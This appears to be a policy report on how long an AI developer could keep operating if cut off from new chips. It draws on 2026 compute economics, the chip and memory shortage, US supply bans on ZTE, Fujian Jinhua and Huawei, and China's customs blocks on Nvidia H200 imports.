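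Something close to this happened in early 2026, when customers had reserved all the capacity due to come online until August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. It argues that prices would have to rise a lot further before demand fell, because many users get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools. The newest rack-scale machines are best for serving the largest models, but H100s were still better value for some training.

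Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's figures for power draw and capacity imply that an H100 does about 1.8 times as much work per watt as an A100, and Google's TPU v6e about 2.8 times as much as its v5e. But electricity is a small part of the cost of keeping a chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 11 cents an hour, while the chip rents for $2.35 an hour, so the owner has little reason to switch it off to save electricity.

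The stronger reason to retire a working chip is that it takes up space and power that a better one could use. An operator whose site has reached its power limit could nearly double its output by replacing A100s with H100s, but only if it can get the H100s. In May, CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reported that chips had overtaken electricity as the tightest limit for most companies, and that Meta had decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it could not buy servers fast enough. A cut-off would force a developer to do the same.

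### Accounting, economic and physical life

The dispute conflated three lifetimes. A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its price. Its economic life ends when the owner would do better to switch it off or replace it, and its physical life ends when it fails beyond repair.

When a developer is cut off from new chips, the accounting life of the chips it already has matters least. It affects reported profits and perhaps what lenders will offer, but a chip computes just as fast after its book value reaches zero. The economic life gets longer, because the developer can't buy better chips and will run each one as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. How much compute the developer keeps therefore depends on how long the chips physically last, and at the replacement rates seen so far, most would still be working after several years. Even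 if Burry is entirely right about the accounts, a cut-off would not make the chips useless in two or three years.

This reasoning fits a developer that owns its chips better than one that rents them. When an old chip holds its value, the owner benefits, while a renter has to pay the going rate when the lease ends or lose the chip to someone who will. SemiAnalysis noted that AI laboratories were renewing their H100 and H200 leases, which kept those chips off the market. A developer under a cut-off would want to do the same, but if the order also forbade renewals, its stock would shrink as its leases ran out, even if all the chips still worked.

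### How fast the rest of the field grows

Two published growth rates for AI compute measure different things. One measures growth in sales. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI cautions that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. By the end of the period covered, Nvidia had booked no sales of its newest chips, called Rubin.

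Sales can grow at a very different rate from the installed stock. If an industry with 100 machines sells 10 more one year and 25 the next, its annual sales rise 150 per cent, while its stock rises 23 per cent, from 110 to 135. With AI chips the two rates are close because so much of the stock is new. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if no chip ever wore out. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock roughly tripled and companies installed 2.7 times as much compute as they had the year before.

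Jason Li gives the latest figure for the stock in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). Total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year when measured in 8-bit arithmetic, the basis for H100-equivalents. Capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times because newer chips are better at this work than their arithmetic speed suggests. These totals include delivered chips that are still waiting for a data centre and chips that owners have since retired, though Epoch AI thinks retirements make little difference.

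If a developer's stock had stayed level for that year, its share of the world's compute would have fallen to 38 per cent of its starting level, and its share of agent-running capacity to 22 per cent. Losing 3 per cent of its chips to breakage, the middle rate from the failure studies, would barely change either figure. If the world's compute grew at a steady 2.6 times a year, the developer's share of it would fall by more than a fifth in three months and by nearly two-fifths in six.

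Its closest rivals have probably been expanding their compute faster than the world average. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with growth of about four times a year. Growth in spending overstates growth in capacity when rents are rising, so the spending figures are a looser guide than the capacity figure. The supply behind this growth is large. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the capacity of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the quarter before.

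All of this concerns the developer's position relative to its competitors. It could still do the same work at the end of the year as at the start, and better algorithms would let it do more. How badly the developer was weakened would depend on whether its customers wanted the best model available or just one that was good enough.

### The shortage of 2026

AI companies faced a mild chip shortage in 2026. A study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, written by supporters of strict limits on chip sales to China, traces the shortage to caution among manufacturers. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they had overbuilt after the pandemic, and a new chip factory takes two to four years to construct. By November 2025, TSMC's chief executive estimated demand at about three times what the company could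 make. TSMC delayed maintenance to keep its 3-nanometre lines running near or above full capacity. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more production, and TSMC turned them down.

Memory was just as scarce. CNAS reports that some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, and prices for flash storage rose more than 300 per cent. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost, according to SemiAnalysis, and some operators delayed or dropped planned clusters. The memory shortage thus kept some existing chips from being used, and rents for machines already running rose again.

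According to CNAS, a company with too little compute can limit what customers use, charge them more, cut research, train smaller models, or serve a worse product. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was limiting use of its products and holding back new features and models because it lacked compute. Brockman said OpenAI's most intense internal conversations were about how to divide compute among teams. In March 2026 Anthropic made its subscribers use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, but left the weekly limits unchanged. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all told investors that they could have used more capacity than they had. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million chips to three million.

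Much of this evidence comes from executives talking to investors, and companies promote themselves when they say they have more demand than they can meet. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an interviewer that OpenAI and Anthropic would quadruple their revenue if they had twice the compute, but he has an interest in selling it to them. Still, rising rents and memory prices support the claim that demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also supports it, estimating in May that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

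The shortage did not stop the companies growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, even though it tightened its limits on customers during that time. A state should be careful about drawing conclusions from this about a cut-off, because Anthropic was still receiving new chips, only fewer than it wanted. Its rivals were also short of chips, so customers annoyed by the limits could not count on finding plenty of capacity elsewhere. If a state cut off only one developer, the others would still be supplied and customers could switch to them.

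Scarcity would help the developer hold out, because its old chips would stay profitable. But it would also spare the chipmakers most of the cost of losing a customer. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved the production capacity to its Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered.

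## What earlier supply cut-offs did to ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and Huawei

Between 2018 and 2020 the United States cut three Chinese technology companies off from American supplies, and each held out for a different length of time. ZTE, which makes phones and network equipment, announced after 24 days that its main business had stopped. Fujian Jinhua, a new maker of memory chips, had to halt its expansion at once and was due to stop production about five months later. Huawei's sales kept growing for more than a year, until the US government closed a gap in its first order. None was an AI developer or an American company, but they are among the best-documented cases of a government stopping a technology company's supplies.

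### ZTE

In 2017 ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, admitted 380 violations of US export rules, including sales of American equipment to Iran, and agreed to $1.19 billion in penalties. The settlement included a seven-year ban on American supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, suspended the ban on condition that ZTE broke no more rules. ZTE assured BIS that it had punished the employees involved, but it had paid almost all of them their bonuses. BIS notified ZTE on 13 March 2018 that it proposed to activate the ban, and activated it on 15 April.

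The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* barred ZTE from buying, using or storing goods, software or technology exported from the United States, and barred everyone else from supplying them to the company. Nobody could install, maintain or repair American equipment that ZTE owned, or use American items to service its other equipment. ZTE had warned BIS that a ban "would effectively destroy the Company".

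American parts made up only 10 to 15 per cent of ZTE's production costs, according to an analyst quoted in Bloomberg's *U.S. Ban Risks Leaving China's Rising Tech Star `Half Dead'* (2018), but ZTE could not easily replace them. It bought 70 per cent of its smartphone chips from Qualcomm, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Madden's *The impact of the ban on exports to ZTE* explained that its mobile base stations processed signals with chips from the American companies Intel and Cavium. Analysts at the Chinese brokerage CICC told Bloomberg that ZTE had one to two months of stock. Asia Times (2018) relayed a similar estimate, based on ZTE's annual report, that the company's own stock would last one month, or two with its agents' supplies.

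ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018), a stock exchange filing of 9 May, disclosed that the company's major operating activities had ceased. The halt may have come even earlier, since VOA dated it to April. Either way, ZTE seems to have stopped before it could have used up two months of parts, probably because the order barred it from using American parts as well as buying them. The stock in its warehouses was therefore of little help. A cut-off that affected only new deliveries would have taken longer to stop production.

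A Bloomberg report from late May, carried by TechCentral, put ZTE's running costs during the halt at 80 to 100 million yuan a day, while most of its 75,000 employees sat idle. Some customers had backed out of agreed deals, and people at the company expected it to lose at least 20 billion yuan (about $3.1 billion).

The ban on ZTE was short, which limited the damage. According to ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement*, revenue fell from 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter to 11.9 billion in the second, then recovered to 19.3 billion in the third and 26.7 billion in the fourth. ZTE lost 7 billion yuan over the year, much of it from a fine. Without the fine and other one-off items, it lost 3.4 billion.

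Four days after ZTE announced the halt, President Trump promised in a tweet quoted by Fortune (2018) to help the company get back into business because the ban would cost too many jobs in China. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted ten years of probation. It also had to replace its board and senior leadership, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). On 2 July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed other companies to maintain ZTE's existing networks and phones for a month. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days.

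ZTE is the strongest case for resupply as leverage, since the United States got almost everything it asked of the company within three months. But the president described the reprieve as a favour to Xi Jinping, during a trade dispute that had little to do with ZTE's offences. When a cut-off threatens a large employer, politicians with other aims may take over the decision to end it from the agency that imposed it.

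ZTE had planned to get its factories working within hours of a deal, and it restarted quickly. In August 2018 its new chairman said it was "back on track". Barrett (2018), in *Embattled ZTE Is Back on Track, But Its Core Problem Remains*, pointed out that the company was as exposed to a supply cut-off as before. ZTE now sells AI servers, and computing products brought in 38 per cent of its 116.8 billion yuan of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to 王 (2026), in *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元*.

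ZTE had also had an earlier warning in March 2016, when BIS first restricted its supplies, then relented after three weeks. According to Cignal AI, a market research firm, ZTE had reason to stockpile components while it negotiated over the following year, and excess stock built up in China. If ZTE built a reserve, little of it was left by April 2018. Parts cost money to hold, and a company that believes it has settled its dispute has little reason to keep paying for them.

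### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a different kind of target because it was still building its business. It had used state money to build a $6 billion plant in south-eastern China to make DRAM chips. A pilot line produced 5,000 usable wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, and the company was within months of a deadline to start full production of about 60,000 a month.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) took effect on 30 October. Companies then needed a licence to send Fujian Jinhua anything covered by US export rules, and BIS would normally refuse one. Suppliers could still deliver goods already in transit, but there was no other grace period. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) gave as the reason that Jinhua's plant was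 nearly complete, probably used American technology and threatened American suppliers. The Justice Department also charged Jinhua with stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American memory maker.

The equipment makers' engineers left almost at once. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes Applied Materials staff packing up on the day of the announcement, often before Jinhua's employees knew about the departure. KLA and Lam Research, two other American toolmakers, also recalled their engineers. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second production line. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker developing Jinhua's memory technology, suspended its work on 31 October.

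Jinhua tried to keep operating, and in November its managers were looking for suppliers in Japan and South Korea. The Chinese toolmaker Naura was still shipping equipment, and trucks were still delivering chemicals. But by early 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, citing the Financial Times, reported that production would halt by March because Jinhua was running out of imported materials.

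Jinhua lost access to new machines, materials and its technology partner at the same time as the toolmakers' engineers, so the engineers' departure alone doesn't explain this collapse. They left in the first days, and the plant was still trying to produce weeks later. Their departure and the loss of new machines stopped the expansion immediately, but the pilot line seems to have lasted until the materials ran low.

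The case of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of flash storage chips, is a somewhat better test of what losing vendor support does. In October 2022 BIS restricted Americans from supporting certain Chinese chip plants, as the South China Morning Post reported. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA began withdrawing staff from China on 12 October, according to Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reports that YMTC lost dozens of support staff and that upgrades to its tools were paused.

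YMTC survived the loss of its vendor engineers, though it may have slowed the company down. In late 2025 YMTC claimed about 12 per cent of the world market for its type of memory, according to Caixin Global (2025). KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* reports that YMTC was planning one of its largest expansions yet. Unlike Jinhua, YMTC already had a working factory and staff who knew how to run it. It could also buy more equipment in China. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese chip plants bought roughly 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic suppliers, up from 25 per cent a year earlier.

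A US court cleared Jinhua of the criminal charges in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024). By then the company had lost more than five years. Han, in *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market*, counts it among the makers of an older type of DRAM, but Sinolytics, in *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight*, judges that it "has made little progress", partly because of sanctions. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), also founded in 2016, was not listed in 2018. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three*, reports that CXMT had 10 per cent of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026. The two companies differed in other ways, so the listing can't explain the whole gap, but it came at a very bad time for Jinhua.

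### Huawei

Huawei had more warning than ZTE or Fujian Jinhua. In May 2018, while ZTE's factories were idle, Bloomberg reported fears of a similar ban on Huawei, which US officials were investigating over sales to Iran. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell it technology covered by US export rules, a trade lawyer told Fortune (2019).

Huawei kept much of its supply after the listing. BIS issued a temporary licence, which it renewed until August 2020, for companies to keep existing Huawei networks and phones working. The rules did not cover most goods made abroad unless American content made up more than a quarter of their value. TSMC therefore kept delivering Kirin phone processors, which Huawei designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. Within weeks, Micron and Intel had also resumed some sales after deciding that certain products were exempt. The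 listing hurt Huawei's phone sales outside China because new models lost Google's apps, but growth in China made up for it. Huawei's total revenue rose 19 per cent in 2019, to 859 billion yuan.

Huawei used this time to stockpile. Its 2019 annual report shows inventories rising 73 per cent in a year, from 96.5 billion yuan to 167.4 billion, or from about two and a half months' cost of sales to nearly four. Reserves of the most important parts were much larger. In May 2020 Nikkei reported that Huawei held up to two years' supply of some American chips for servers and base stations.

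BIS closed the main gap that same month by requiring a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American tools or software, which nearly every advanced factory uses. Factories had until 14 September to deliver chips already in production. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and spent the four months before the deadline finishing old ones. In August BIS extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so Huawei could not buy a competitor's processor without a licence either.

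Huawei's sales fell as soon as the deliveries stopped. Its published results imply that revenue in the last quarter of 2020 was 11 per cent lower than a year earlier. In 2021 revenue fell 29 per cent, to 637 billion yuan. Part of that fall came from the sale of its budget phone brand, Honor, but the ban led to that sale, because Honor could buy chips again under a new owner.

Huawei's phone sales began to fall before its chip stockpile ran out. The research firm Counterpoint found that Huawei's supply of Kirin chips lasted until the third quarter of 2022, about two years after TSMC's last deliveries. Huawei made the chips last by selling far fewer phones. A company that cannot replace its stock has good reason to ration it from the start, so its sales can suffer long before the stock is gone.

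Huawei took about three years to find a domestic replacement for the chips it had lost. In August 2023 it released a phone with a processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. But some of Huawei's recovery came from getting round the ban. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in one of Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, and TSMC stopped supplying the customer that had ordered it.

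By 2026 Huawei's revenue had recovered, but its profits had not. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) gives revenue of 467.8 billion yuan for the first half of the year, the first time Huawei had passed the 454 billion yuan it took in the first half of 2020, before the chip deliveries stopped. Huawei spent 121.4 billion yuan on research and development, about 26 per cent of revenue. Telecompaper's *Huawei profits fall in H1 on revenues up 10%* (2026) attributes the lower profit to this spending, costlier inputs and a different mix of products.

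Huawei also leads China's phone market again. Its shipments rose 17.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *China Smartphone Market Q3 2026* (Baburajan, 2026). *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the market as a whole shrank. Memory for AI chips is still a weakness. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker yet produces high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei ships its own without saying where it comes from.

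### Why the delays differed

| Action | Warning or grace period | Stock | First serious harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, April 2018 | About a month's notice | One to two months of parts | Main business stopped within 24 days | Ban lifted after 89 days |
| Fujian Jinhua, October 2018 | None, except for goods in transit | A few months of materials | Expansion stopped within days; production due to halt within about five months | Little progress since |
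| Huawei, May 2019 | A year of public speculation | About two and a half months on average at the end of 2018 | Phone sales abroad fell, but total revenue kept rising | Stockpiling, then a wider rule |
| Huawei, May 2020 | Four months to finish orders | Nearly four months on average, up to two years for some chips | Revenue fell in the first quarter after deliveries stopped | New domestic phone chip after about three years |

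Inventory only partly explains how these companies fared. ZTE could not legally use much of what it had, and Huawei's sales fell while it still had chips. Huawei kept growing in 2019 mainly because it could still buy substitutes, including its most important processors from Taiwan. After BIS stopped those processor purchases, Huawei's large stockpile kept its network business supplied and softened the fall in sales, but didn't prevent it.

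Advance warning helped only companies that could act on it. A month's notice was too short for ZTE to redesign its products around other chips, and stockpiling American parts would have helped little because the order also banned using them. Huawei had the money to stockpile, and its suppliers had chips to sell.

An AI developer in 2026 might get the same warning but be unable to stockpile chips, because manufacturers have already sold most of their output. Stored chips also earn nothing and become outdated as newer ones are released. The developer's best preparation would be to install every chip it could get and extend its leases before the cut-off order came.

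Dependence on vendors' service staff mattered most for Jinhua, which was still learning to run its plant. An AI cluster needs vendors' engineers mainly for difficult repairs, so an established developer is more like YMTC in this respect. A developer that had just received a new type of rack would be more like Jinhua.

The cut-offs also hurt American suppliers. Applied Materials had counted on Jinhua for "meaningful" sales and gave investors a weak forecast in November 2018. Shares in two American makers of optical parts fell sharply when BIS banned sales to ZTE.

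### Where the comparison breaks down

ZTE and Huawei needed a new chip for every phone they sold. An AI developer can keep selling the output of the chips it already has, few of which fail in a year, so ZTE's halt after 24 days doesn't indicate how soon a developer would have to stop. Jinhua is a closer match, because its installed machines could keep running after the listing. But a chip plant uses up chemicals and other materials every day, while a data centre mainly needs electricity and cooling, which an order against chips would not affect. A developer would probably be unable to expand, as Jinhua was when its second production line stopped, but it probably wouldn't run out of materials as Jinhua did.

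There are also only three cases, and each company had troubles besides the ban. Jinhua faced criminal charges, ZTE paid a huge fine and Huawei lost access to some foreign telecoms networks. Washington also chose when to act, and listed Jinhua just before the plant could start full production. That order's success doesn't mean a similar one would work as well against an established company.

All three companies were Chinese, so the United States could use export law against them. That law mainly governs goods leaving the country, and the government would need other powers to stop deliveries to a developer on US soil. The three companies also had their own government's support. Beijing negotiated for ZTE and paid for much of Jinhua's plant, and Huawei had a large home market and a domestic chipmaker to turn to. A developer cut off by its own government could not count on such help, so Huawei's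 recovery is probably a poor guide to how that developer would fare.

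## China's import blocks on Nvidia chips for its own companies

Since 2025 China has used customs controls to keep Nvidia chips from Chinese AI developers. This is the closest real case to a state cutting off resupply at home. In the summer of 2025 officials advised companies not to buy the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and in January 2026 customs agents received orders to stop the more powerful H200. Hardly any H200s entered the mainland for the next seven months, and by November about 600,000 were reportedly in Hong Kong. But Beijing wanted its developers to buy Chinese chips and did not want to weaken any of them. It let some imports through when compute ran short. American export limits also restricted these companies' supplies, so the effects of the two policies are hard to separate.

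### From advice to inspections

The H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed, which originally kept it within US export limits for China, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales, but it relented about three months later. Beijing then turned against the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*, the central government argued that Chinese processors could now match it.

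At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had written to companies to discourage them from using the chip, especially for government work, and had asked some why they needed it when Chinese chips were available. The letters did not ban the H20, but within weeks Nvidia had told suppliers, including Samsung and the packaging company Amkor, to stop work on it, according to The Information.

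Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In the quarter that ended in October, it sold about $50 million, even though it again had some American export licences. The company blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors, so Chinese officials' advice against buying the chips was probably only part of the reason.

In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a graphics card Nvidia had cut down to meet American rules. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) instead says the card failed because Chinese companies had little interest in it, as they hoped Washington would soon allow something better. Both accounts may be right, since companies that didn't much want the card could easily comply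 with the order.

That autumn, customs officers at major ports began strict checks on chip shipments, according to the Financial Times. They first checked that companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the 6000D, and later widened the checks to all advanced chips, including those smuggled in breach of American rules. A company that ignored the advice now risked losing its shipment.

### The January 2026 block

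President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. Access to the H200 mattered much more than access to the H20, because the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory. Alibaba and ByteDance each reportedly wanted about 200,000 H200s.

Nvidia began producing H200 chips before Beijing had approved their purchase. In early January 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that purchase orders implied official approval and that H200s were already "flowing through the line". *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed his remarks along with a report that Chinese officials had asked some companies to halt their orders and might require them to buy domestic chips.

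The first report that China had ordered customs agents to block Nvidia's H200 chips came on 14 January, shortly after Washington set out its conditions for the sales, according to Trivium China's *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026). Server makers and technology companies also received a customs notice to halt imports, according to MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026). Reuters reported that officials had called companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. Other reports that week said that Beijing would allow imports under "special circumstances". Officials did not publish a definition of "necessary" or "special circumstances".

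The Financial Times reported that makers of H200 parts paused production within days of the order, although some had been working around the clock to prepare for March deliveries. Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from China.

### Exemptions

Beijing began to make exceptions before the end of the month. Reuters reported that the government had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, and had approved purchases by DeepSeek, on conditions that officials were still working out. These approvals led to no sales for months. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed", according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

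The same article describes a second loosening in July. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total for all companies might be less than 200,000. A few days later Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number shipped so far was "trivial", though the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he was referring to shipments to both mainland China and Hong Kong.

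ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was granting import licences case by case and that most of each company's US allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong has its own customs border, so chips can arrive there without passing mainland customs. But it cannot supply the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) says the companies could use the chips only in Hong Kong, but Reuters' sources said that China had let some into the mainland.

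Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Reuters also reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in the preceding months, and that small additional quantities had come in through intermediaries. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

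| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| American allowance | Up to about 1,000,000 (ten companies, up to 100,000 each) |
| Total Beijing was considering in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large companies | About 10,000 |

If Beijing keeps to the total it was considering in July, at least 400,000 of the chips in Hong Kong will never be allowed into mainland China. The 10,000 chips that a company did get are about three-fifths of the number of GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. They would be useful for research or for training a mid-sized model, but a single new data centre can hold more than 400,000 Blackwell chips.

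The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost $18 billion. Kessler's testimony implies that almost none had reached Hong Kong by mid-July, so nearly all 600,000 would have had to arrive during roughly that quarter. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales under other countries, or the two sources may have overestimated the stock.

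### The workstation card and Nvidia's withdrawal

In September Beijing signalled that it might allow a different chip, which Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* identified as the RTX Pro 5500, made for high-end professional computers. Liu also reported that Chinese AI companies were struggling to find enough compute for their chatbots and agents. The industry ministry asked companies for their purchase plans and told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). ByteDance wanted about a million cards because Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could not meet its needs.

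By 20 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than 3 million cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, and orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Another said Nvidia had warned its partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for. That would give the three companies roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, with samples in December and commercial deliveries from early 2027.

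By this point Nvidia's production limited the supply of these cards more than either government did. Stan reports that Nvidia was expected to give much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin. A government that blocks imports during a shortage may therefore be unable to restore the supply later, because the vendor has promised the production to others.

The H200 trade stopped again in November, this time because Nvidia stopped shipping the chips. Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes Nvidia's new management as much more cautious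 about China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that Nvidia's sales to China were under heavier scrutiny in the United States. At the start of December 2026, the large internet companies had a few tens of thousands of H200s that both governments had approved, and were waiting for the workstation cards.

### How an unpublished block works

Chinese regulators told the largest companies which chips they preferred them to buy, and the companies had good reason to listen because they depend on official goodwill. Customs agents then stopped shipments to those that ordered Nvidia chips anyway. Case-by-case exemptions let officials decide how many chips came in, who got them and for what purpose, which an ordinary tariff or ban would not have done. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips where possible for running finished models (inference) and to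 keep the H200s for training.

Officials put the unpublished block in place quickly. They were asking companies to pause orders in the first week of January, and customs agents had their instructions by January 14. The block was also easy to reverse because there was no regulation to repeal, and officials never had to defend it in public. The industry ministry and the state planning commission did not answer Reuters' questions about the chips in Hong Kong. In July, while the policy was visibly changing, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said the country's position on American chip exports "has been consistent".

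The companies bore much of the burden. They could not read the rule, so they had to guess which purchases counted as necessary and how long the restriction would last, which made it hard to plan a data centre around a particular chip. The wait at the border also cost money. If each of the 600,000 H200s could have earned $2.35 an hour, the H100 rental price in March 2026, the owners were losing about $1 billion a month. The true loss would be smaller, because many of the chips would have had no server or data centre ready.

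Vagueness probably worked against Beijing too. A company that knows it will never get H200s will order Chinese chips and start adapting its software to them. If the rule may change next month, the company has a reason to wait, or to buy H200s and store them just outside the border. The orders placed before Beijing had approved anything and the stock in Hong Kong suggest many companies thought the rule might change.

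### Effects on the developers

None of the large developers had to stop work. Alibaba and ByteDance released new flagship models in February 2026, a month after the customs order, but they would have trained those models on chips they already had. The blocks hurt the developers' growth, and that harm is harder to see from outside. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 was 24 per cent lower than a year earlier, and the company said its full-year spending would fall short of its plans because of the supply of AI chips. American limits contributed to that supply problem, so Beijing's blocks can't account for the whole drop.

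DeepSeek's experience shows that switching to domestic chips can cause technical problems and delays. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's processors, but that persistent technical problems had forced it to return to Nvidia chips for training. It used Huawei's chips for inference instead, and the model came out late. This account relies on anonymous sources and covers a single project that began before the customs checks, but it is consistent with the later exemptions, which favoured training.

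Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese chipmakers' share of China's AI server market had grown to 41 per cent in 2025, while Nvidia's had fallen to 55 per cent from about 95 per cent in 2022. Most of that shift came before the January order, and the American controls that began in 2022 probably explain more of it than Beijing's guidance does. Fadilpasic reports that the developer Zhipu had opened a one-gigawatt data centre without Nvidia chips by September 2026, and concludes that Chinese companies "got by just fine" without Nvidia. That conclusion is too optimistic, because companies with enough domestic chips would not have tried to buy $35 billion worth of cards designed for workstations.

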